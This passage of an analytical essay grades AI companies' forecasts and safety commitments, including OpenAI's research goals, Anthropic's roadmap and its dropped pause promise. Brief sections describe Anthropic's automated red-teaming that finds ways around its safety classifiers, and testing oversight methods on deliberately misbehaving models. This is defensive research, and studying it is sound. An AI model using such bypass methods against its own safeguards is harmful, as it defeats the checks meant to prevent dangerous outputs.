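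However, the test came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and Kinniment and colleagues also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Extrapolating back at that rate gives the best public models a time horizon of about 17 hours, or two working days, in early September. OpenAI's unreleased models may have been further ahead.

The models did much worse when they had to decide what was worth doing. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees on any task. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 65% against that standard. The models tended to reuse existing ideas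 and settle for their first attempt.

Those results are stronger evidence against a fully automated researcher than against an intern, because interns aren't expected to match permanent staff and designing a useful new test is not a "well-defined" task.

Testing the October 2025 wording, about accelerating OpenAI's researchers, requires different evidence. The closest outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a rival company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. Outsiders can't check the estimate fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence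 that METR found most informative.

OpenAI met its goal on time under the lenient reading, which uses the September definition. Whether it did so under the strict reading is undetermined. It probably met the original goal too, given what METR found at a similar company, but it supported the claim of faster research mainly with activity figures and its own staff's impressions.

OpenAI had mixed incentives when judging its own forecast. Declaring success impresses investors and recruits, but it can also attract regulation, which the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, wanted. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published an essay at about the same time calling for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Someone making that argument also has a reason to say that automated research is close.

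### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, which made the latest deadline 10 September 2025. He added that it might be writing essentially all of the code within a year. Amodei gave a number and a date, which OpenAI's leaders had not done for the quality of their intern, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

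He was discussing the effect of AI on jobs, so he probably meant code in general. If so, he was wrong. In April 2025 the heads of Google and Microsoft put the share at their companies at roughly 30%, and there is no sign that it tripled across the industry by September. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense".

In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the claim that month and concluded that it was probably false even for Anthropic as a whole, although it may have been true of some teams, or if throwaway scripts counted.

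Whether a forecast about AI's share of coding proves right can depend on which code is counted. Suppose that in one month a company's engineers write 1,000 lines that go into its products. AI writes another 1,000 such lines, plus 8,000 lines of scripts that people run once and delete. AI has then written 90% of all the code but only 50% of the code in the products. Neither figure measures how much work AI has saved, because people might never have written most of those scripts by hand.

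Anthropic's later figures suggest that AI's share of the company's code reached 90% some time in 2026. In January, a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If the share reached 90% only in September, it took 18 months, three times Amodei's outer limit of six months.

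Read strictly, the forecast was therefore wrong. A lenient grader could call it correct by counting only Anthropic's own code and allowing a delay of up to a year. A reader of jessicata's list questioned the common assumption that a narrower scope is more charitable, since AI might write a larger share of code at companies that do routine work than at Anthropic.

Narrowing the scope also gave Anthropic more influence over the outcome. It can encourage its own engineers to use Claude, which it sells, but it can't decide how programmers around the world work. It also knows what share of its own code Claude writes, while outsiders have to rely on what it publishes.

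OpenAI's goal has held up better than Amodei's forecast, but it was also vaguer. Amodei gave a number, so his forecast could be clearly wrong. Scoring forecasts without accounting for this difference would encourage other executives to avoid giving numbers.

### Eight more forecasts

Each forecast in the table comes from a company that develops AI or from someone who works there, and concerns a kind of AI the company was building. By the start of December 2026, each forecast had come true or passed its deadline, and there is enough public evidence to grade it under at least one interpretation. No person appears more than twice. The table leaves out safety promises because they are commitments rather than forecasts. The forecasts were chosen to cover a range of companies and subjects, so the share that came true isn't an estimate of how often such forecasts come true.

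| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, December 2023 | Its largest Gemini model would be available early in 2024 | Google released it on 8 February 2024 | Hit | Hit |
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | AI beat people at some tasks but did worse at others | Miss | Miss |
| Elon Musk (Tesla), January 2025 | Tesla would sell unsupervised self-driving rides in Austin in June | Rides began on 22 June, with a Tesla employee in each car | Miss | Hit |
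| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025 | An AI assistant would reach more than a billion people in 2025 | Meta counted a billion monthly users of its own assistant by May | Hit | Hit |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), February 2025 | GPT-4.5 within weeks and GPT-5 within months | GPT-4.5 came out after two weeks and GPT-5 after six months | Hit | Hit |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | Models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | By February 2026 the best time horizon was 14.5 hours at 50% success, but about an hour at 80% | Undetermined | Hit |
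| Sam Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | ChatGPT's adult mode would arrive in December | OpenAI postponed it | Miss | Miss |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 | AI solved long-open problems in mathematics | Hit | Hit |

jessicata's list includes the Musk forecast about human intelligence, Schrittwieser's forecast, and OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, which seems to come from OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025).

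The product dates that companies met were mostly for products that were nearly finished. When Altman promised GPT-4.5 within weeks, OpenAI had already trained the model and mainly had to decide when to release it, so his forecast was close to a statement of intention. But control over a release didn't guarantee that it would happen on time. On the livestream about the research intern, Altman confirmed that the adult mode would arrive in December, only weeks away, and OpenAI missed the date.

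On that livestream Altman also said that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, but he explicitly declined to promise that it would stay. The company removed it from ChatGPT less than four months later. This was a change of intention, but users who took his statement as a commitment had reason to feel misled.

A forecast can be correct and still greatly underestimate what happens. OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and AI's achievements in mathematics that year were far bigger. The forecast was correct because it set a minimum, but it would have been much too low as an estimate of the discoveries' size.

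### Why lists of predictions fill up with failures

Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded in her list, she marked one correct, one partially correct, and nine false or mostly false. Eight of those nine overestimated how fast AI would advance, and the other, her own, underestimated it. Only two of the 11 came from heads of AI companies, Musk and Amodei, so the list is weak evidence about AI companies' forecasts.

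She calls the list a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. Someone who expects little to change next year has less reason to say so, and others have less reason to quote them.

Timing creates a similar bias even when the list includes everyone. Imagine 11 experts who each name a different year, from 2025 to 2035, in which AI will first run a company. Suppose it happens in 2030, so their average forecast is exactly right. At the end of 2027, three of the forecasts have come due, and all three were too early. A grader would conclude that experts are far too optimistic, because the five who named a year after 2030 can't be shown wrong yet.

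A list of failed forecasts also over-represents people who forecast often. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Someone who predicts an event for "next year" every year until it happens will have many misses and one hit. The misses are real errors, but the number of misses depends partly on how often the person was asked.

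A grader can avoid these problems by recording every forecast that meets an inclusion rule before its outcome is known, and by keeping unresolved forecasts on the list. One unresolved forecast is from Anthropic, which said in 2025 that it expected AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

### Revenue projections

AI companies also forecast their own revenue, with much less freedom to define success. Accountants have rules for counting revenue, and auditors check the accounts of listed companies. Investors who relied on a projection have a strong reason to compare it with the result.

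The table uses the companies' projections to investors, which leaked to the press. OpenAI's results are less certain because they come from press reports, while Anthropic's come from its 2026 securities filing.

| Projection | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI in late 2022, for 2024 | $1 billion | About $3.7 billion |
| OpenAI in autumn 2024, for 2025 | $11.6 billion | About $13.1 billion |
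| Anthropic in early 2025, for 2027 | $12 billion in its base case, $34.5 billion in its best case | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone |
| Anthropic in October 2025, for the yearly rate at the end of 2026 | $20 billion to $26 billion | A yearly rate of $68 billion by the third quarter of 2026 |

All four projections were too low, some by a factor of two or more. One might have expected them to be too high, because a start-up seeking investment has a reason to overstate its projections, as the comparison of audiences for earnings guidance suggested.

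The low projections don't prove that the companies were cautious. Suppose Anthropic had privately expected a yearly rate of $15 billion and told investors $20 billion. Its shading would have been +5, but with a result of 68 the recorded error would still be

R − F = (68 − 15) − 5 = 48

Unexpectedly fast growth can hide a lot of exaggeration in a company's forecasts. When revenue grows several-fold a year, a modest error in the forecast growth rate also produces a large error in the forecast total. If a company expects revenue to triple and it grows sixfold, the forecast will be half the actual figure.

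Survivorship bias also affects this comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic are the two most successful companies of their kind, and people rarely look up the old projections of start-ups that failed. Even OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets, as well as its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2026. Its spending projections have also been too low. In September 2025, according to press reports, it raised its forecast of the cash it would use up by 2029 to $115 billion, about $80 billion more than it had previously expected.

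Within a few weeks in early 2025, Anthropic showed investors revenue projections that proved far too low, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast about code that proved too early. The company's forecasts were evidently not all biased towards optimism. One possible reason for the difference is that a finance department builds a revenue projection from customers and prices, knowing that investors will check it, whereas Amodei was answering a question on stage.

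### The AGI clause

Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, a great deal of money depended for several years on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft, which first invested in 2019, received rights to use OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and its own board would decide when the company had built it.

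OpenAI had nearly complete control over the artificial general intelligence (AGI) milestone. It did the research, knew the results first, and could declare that it had reached AGI, which would end the access of Microsoft, its largest investor, to its best technology. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves plenty of room for judgement, so Microsoft had to worry about an early declaration. The board belonged to a nonprofit with a duty to the public, which was meant to keep commercial motives out of the decision, but this didn't assure Microsoft that its own interests would be protected.

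According to press reports, a 2023 agreement between the companies added a financial test that defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Profit is much easier to check than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from useful software that falls far short of human abilities, or build a highly intelligent system and give it away.

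On 28 October 2025, the day of the livestream about the research intern, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

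OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but the expert panel had to agree. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, since it would stop sharing revenue once the panel agreed, and the panel was there to reject a premature claim. The experts would still have had to interpret the same vague definition of AGI. OpenAI accepted no such panel for its research intern forecast, where no other company's money depended on the outcome.

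In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. Declaring AGI therefore no longer changes what OpenAI owes, so the company has lost its main financial reason to declare it early.

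## AI companies' safety commitments

A company that promises to test its models for some danger is also forecasting that it will run the tests. The forecast can turn out wrong if the company breaks the promise or changes it before the tests are due.

Graders easily overlook changed promises if they work from a company's latest list. Suppose a company makes ten commitments, keeps six, breaks one, and withdraws three before their deadlines. It has kept six of the seven commitments on its current list (86%), but six of the ten on its original list (60%). The company may have had good reasons to withdraw the three, such as finding that a planned safeguard didn't work, but people who relied on the original list still didn't get what it led them to expect.

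### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to publish reports on what their models can and can't do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

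In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

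The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%.)

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company scores zero whether it broke a promise or kept it and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. A company might also have good reason to say little about how it guards its model weights, since the details could help a thief. However, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to pass, so the others could probably have said more.

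High scores can also mislead. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them passed automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions had the opposite effect. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

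The wording made some of the commitments very hard to break. The companies that signed in July 2023 limited them to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company that never built such a model could have kept its word without doing anything. Other commitments were to goals like "advancing privacy", which almost any company can claim to be pursuing.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were closer to what the White House asked for even before they signed.

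### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged that over the next four years it would give this problem 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%.

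The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people understood it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge would have been worth 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2025, the team's share for that year would have been 1%.

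The pledge also didn't specify how much the team would get in its first year, so a strict grader has to wait until July 2027, and even then would need figures that OpenAI doesn't publish. A lenient grader might count safety research by OpenAI's other teams. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, which is strong evidence that it didn't do what most people thought it had promised.

### Anthropic's safety roadmap

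In February 2026 Anthropic published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with dates. Anthropic logs changes to the list, and its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals it has completed, changed or dropped. This makes the roadmap much easier to grade than most companies' promises, although the public version leaves out some sensitive details.

Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable." Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company says they are not hard commitments, though it accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it. The goals are therefore closer to targets than to promises. Anthropic also stated, in words rather than numbers, how confident it was of meeting some of them. The company itself decides whether it has met each goal.

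The table covers every goal that Anthropic had completed or retired by early December 2026.

| Goal | Stated confidence | First deadline | Anthropic's verdict | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on keeping customers' data | High | 1 April | Completed 29 March | Hit | Hit |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | High | 1 April | Completed by 2 April | Undetermined | Hit |
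| Plan for working on isolated networks | None | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly" achieved | Miss | Hit |
| Policy proposals | None | 1 July | Completed | Hit | Hit |
| Prototype for verifying a model's outputs | None | 30 September | "Broadly" achieved "in full" | Undetermined | Hit |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | High for some parts, moderate for others | 1 October | Retired 19 October | Miss | Partial |
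| Automated search for weaknesses in safeguards | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October | Undetermined | Hit |

The data report covered customers whose requests and answers Anthropic doesn't store, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic had promised that within six weeks of finishing the report it would either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, saying that other internal processes would create enough pressure to improve its practices. Outsiders can check the announcement, but they can't check the report because it is internal.

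Anthropic had also promised to begin its security projects by 1 April. On 2 April it said it had begun two, so it was at most a day late and may have been on time.

#### The deadline that moved

One of the security projects was a small-scale trial of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside world. The first phase, due on 15 May, was an inventory of what this would need, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed this phase to 30 September to put the resources into a broader set of security improvements. It added that it had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

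The delay may well have been the right decision. Anthropic had said it would try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it couldn't carry them out, and it gave a different reason for the delay. The new date also fell within the six months that its February goal had allowed for answering each project's main questions. But anyone who had planned around 15 May had to wait another four and a half months, so the strict grade is a miss.

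In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal, but the word "broadly" doesn't specify what was left undone. Anthropic had built prototype environments and made an inventory, but had not focused on physical security controls, which were part of its description of the project. The deadline applied only to the inventory and the analysis, so leaving out the physical controls alone doesn't mean Anthropic missed the revised date. Its update mentions tests of how much the measures would slow work, but gives no estimate of how long they would take to introduce.

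A typing error also shows why graders should save more than one copy of a page. Anthropic's roadmap as of May (2026) gave the new deadline as 15 September. Anthropic's later roadmap (2026) records that the company corrected the date in late July to 30 September. A grader with only the earlier copy would have marked the project as two weeks late.

#### Changed names and misleading dates

The other security project was a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that Anthropic can tell whether they came from a particular set of weights. If an attacker secretly altered the model, the check should fail. Anthropic reported that its prototype works on the systems that serve its customers. It renamed the project "inference verification" because "provable" suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. The original goal was to sign outputs "reliably, provably",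 but Anthropic didn't say in the update whether the prototype does this.

Anthropic's log makes its record on the policy goal look worse than it was. The company had promised to publish "ambitious" proposals for managing the risks of AI by 1 July, and it recorded the goal as complete on 8 July. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, had reported their publication on 10 June, three weeks before the deadline. Whether the proposals were as ambitious as promised is a matter of opinion.

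#### The test that finished early

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, which are separate systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It pays outsiders who find ways around them. In February it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find such weaknesses at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, because it had a technical plan but the research might not work out.

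Anthropic finished the work in October. The comparison used eight questions from the outsiders' contests and three generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. Anthropic's automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had said in February that it would use its contests as the standard, so it didn't choose the comparison after seeing the result.

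The strict grade is undetermined for two reasons. The original goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic described a test of only the biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic also compared its system with the best single submission for each combination. Even if the system beat each person's best attempt, hundreds of people working separately may have found a wider variety of weaknesses.

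#### The goal that Anthropic retired

The most complicated goal concerned Claude's Constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic promised to keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess whether Claude's behaviour fits it. The assessments would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic also promised to test its methods thoroughly, probably on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

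In July Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public version of the document, and called this a clarification. It had originally promised an update within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", but the 90 days would now start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. If staff revise the document in January and Anthropic deploys a model trained on the revision in May, the original wording seems to require publication in April, but the new wording allows the company to wait until August.

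The whole goal was due on 1 October. On 19 October Anthropic retired it "in its current form" while reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful. It reported that the public Constitution was up to date and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, included evidence from interpretability. It had checked a sample of training data but no longer did so routinely, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed. It had tested its methods less extensively than it had intended.

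Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessments that didn't depend on interpretability, which seem to include most of this testing, but it warned at the time that it would need to do more before it could call the testing thorough. It fell short, so a strict grader would record a miss, although Anthropic recorded the goal as neither met nor missed. If Anthropic had retired the goal on 30 September, a grader could have recorded only a withdrawal.

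#### Goals still open

Two goals are due on 1 January 2027: a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and a central record of important AI development work, which AI would check for suspicious activity. The broader security improvements that delayed the work on isolated networks are due in July 2027.

Anthropic has also promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. The proposal is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent. As of early December, Anthropic had not announced that it was complete.

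Anthropic had done related work. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced one partnership in September and noted that there was no settled system for funding embedded evaluation. Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A lenient grader might count that essay towards the December goal, but Amodei called it an early outline.

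Another policy goal is for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for limiting the speed of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Anthropic can miss this goal only by publishing neither, so meeting it will be weak evidence that the company can forecast its own work.

#### Why the record can't show calibration

Anthropic has two hits, two misses and three undetermined results on the strict reading, and six hits and one partial success on the lenient reading. Neither count shows whether Anthropic's stated confidence was justified.

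Anthropic expressed high confidence throughout for only two of the goals, and on the lenient reading it met both. If "highly confident" means 95%, a calibrated forecaster would meet both about 90% of the time, but a forecaster with a 60% success rate would still do so 36% of the time. A grader would need about 60 independent goals to measure a success rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points. That would take almost six years at the roadmap's pace of seven goals in eight months.

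These goals aren't independent either, since the same decision about resources can delay several of them. Anthropic's "high" and "moderate", like Altman's "plausible", have no percentages attached.

Early completion also makes an unfinished record look better than it should. The search for weaknesses in safeguards was counted three months before its deadline because it succeeded, whereas a goal heading for failure usually stays open until its deadline. The fairest count would include only goals whose deadlines have passed, which leaves six.

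### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company would pause scaling or delay the release of its models if they were advancing faster than its safeguards. Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

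Anthropic's promise had exceptions. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

The promise also became weaker. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and found that in October 2024 Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention this change. The company kept some narrower promises, such as pausing the training of a model that needed stronger security until that security was ready.

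On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, which is mostly to maintain its existing protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still says it will delay development of a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until it believes it no longer has a significant lead. As part of the same change, Anthropic introduced the roadmap and regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models.

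#### The case for dropping it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, defended it publicly. The company's main argument is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky also thought that the strictest security standards weren't yet achievable and that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments.

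The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate how dangerous its models were. If the company decided that a model had reached a dangerous level, it might have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work. Removing these consequences should make it easier for Anthropic to admit how dangerous a model is.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. It could have left the promise to pause in place and then used the exception for reckless competitors, but that would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than retaining one it wouldn't keep.

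#### The case against

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the revision abandons many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also examines how far Anthropic broke its promises. Other critics recall employees telling them that the policy was an explicit commitment and that they should hold the company to it. Karnofsky himself had described "if-then" commitments in a 2024 report, in which a company promises particular safeguards if its models become dangerous in particular ways.

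Many people had understood the policy as an Odyssean promise, one that binds the speaker to a course of action. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible warning, because Anthropic would have had to give up so much. A Risk Report in which Anthropic identified an unacceptable danger and then justified going ahead would get much less attention.

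The argument from competition is a better defence of the revision than of the original promise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it wrote exceptions to deal with reckless ones. Outsiders can't tell whether it sincerely expected to pause if necessary and later changed its mind, or always thought a pause unlikely and announced more than it believed.

Anthropic said its models had not yet reached the higher danger levels when it revised the policy. It therefore withdrew its promise to pause before the situations that would have tested that promise most. Anthropic never openly refused to pause, but its employees and the lawmakers who used such frameworks as a model had less to rely on than they may have thought.

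The company's later statements set different conditions. In June 2026 it supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop together, according to Fortune (2026). In November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise has no measurable threshold, and Anthropic would decide whether the condition had been met.

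### Changes that companies don't point out

Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause, but companies make many smaller changes without explaining them. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one and traced their commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies. The resulting list has 710 entries. Zhu counted anything from a firm "must" to a tentative "may" as a commitment.

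A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how firmly it bound the company, or what would happen after a bad test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which commitment or kind of commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
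| Which commitment or kind of commitment changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

The companies failed to fully identify 64% of the changes. On the lenient measure, which counts any mention specific enough to locate the change, they failed to identify 30%.

Google DeepMind only partly announced a change to its framework. One danger threshold had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The company removed the number and the years, leaving only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was much clearer about one of its changes, telling readers that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

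These percentages cover only the eight revisions for which the company published some account. xAI published none for its four revisions, which contained another 88 material changes. Counting those changes as unannounced would raise the strict figure from 64% to about 71%.

#### Were the commitments getting weaker?

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these lowers the share to just under half of all material changes. Zhu classed a change as a weakening even if it also made the commitment stronger in another way. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

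Companies seemed less open about changes that weakened their commitments. They failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies were about equally likely to mention the two kinds of change, but more likely to be vague about those that weakened a commitment.

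A weaker commitment isn't always worse for safety. A company might drop a test because it found a better one, or replace a rule that everybody ignored. Zhu's measure doesn't show that companies hid anything on purpose, since whoever writes a summary may describe the main themes and forget individual sentences.

#### How far to trust the figures

Versions of Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of classification and most of the checks. Zhu, who had written the rules, then reviewed the disputed cases, and no other person classified the changes independently. Anthropic was also one of the companies studied, but leaving it out lowers the share of weakenings only from 75% to 67%.

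The lenient figure is the least reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the cases on which the models disagreed, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. When two other Claude models classified a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether companies had announced the changes was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change.

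The percentages also depend on how much text counts as one item. If a framework splits one promise into three sentences and the company's summary mentions only one, the study can record two unannounced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict figure fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%. The evidence shows that companies' summaries leave out a lot, but it doesn't establish an exact percentage.

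Companies sometimes replace a document without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. In one, Meta narrowed its framework to cover only models that exceeded the most capable ones available, and no longer those that matched them. Someone who later checked whether Meta had kept its promise would have found different wording under the same version number.

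### What the law requires

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. According to Zhu, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must review their frameworks at least once a year. With every update, they must include a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and they must give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

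Neither set of rules requires a company to list every commitment it has changed. A company could probably comply by writing that it had made its safeguard requirements more flexible to keep up with new research. That gives a reason but doesn't tell readers which requirements it loosened. Summaries haven't visibly improved since the California law took effect. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

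A marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion solves much of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of the eight revisions of its scaling policy. Zhu checked one of these revisions in detail and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries fully identified only three. But Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy for version 3.0, the largest revision. The announcement of that version explained the decision about pausing but fully identified only 28 of the 86 material changes.

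A list of changes is also less useful if readers can't check it against the earlier text. Anthropic's separate framework for meeting its legal duties has a changelog that describes four versions. When Zhu collected the documents, the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them.

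## Ways to make such forecasts more trustworthy

A company that misses its dates because its staff are sincerely optimistic needs a different remedy from one that announces dates it doesn't expect to meet. The recorded error was *R* − *F* = (*Y* − *B*) + *m* − *s*, and governments and medical researchers have tried a remedy for each term.

| Term | Remedy | Where people have tried it |
| --- | --- | --- |
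| Honest error, *Y* − *B* | Start from the results of similar past cases | Transport projects |
| Shading, *s* | Have someone with no stake make the forecast | Government budgets |
| Adjustment, *m* | Define the outcome in advance and let someone else check it | Clinical trials |

### Starting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting is a response to the planning fallacy. The planner collects similar finished projects, divides each one's final cost by its estimate, and sorts the ratios. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI did this for railways in 2004 for Britain's Department for Transport. Half of the projects cost no more than 1.4 times their estimates, and 80% cost no more than 1.57 times. A new railway project with an estimate of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £140 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £157 million for an 80% chance. The department told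 planners to add such allowances.

This method treats every project in the class alike. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested starting from the class average and moving towards the planner's own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved informative. The thesis students took 55.5 days on average after predicting 33.9, with a correlation of 0.77. If predicted and actual times were equally spread out, a student who predicted 20 days should expect

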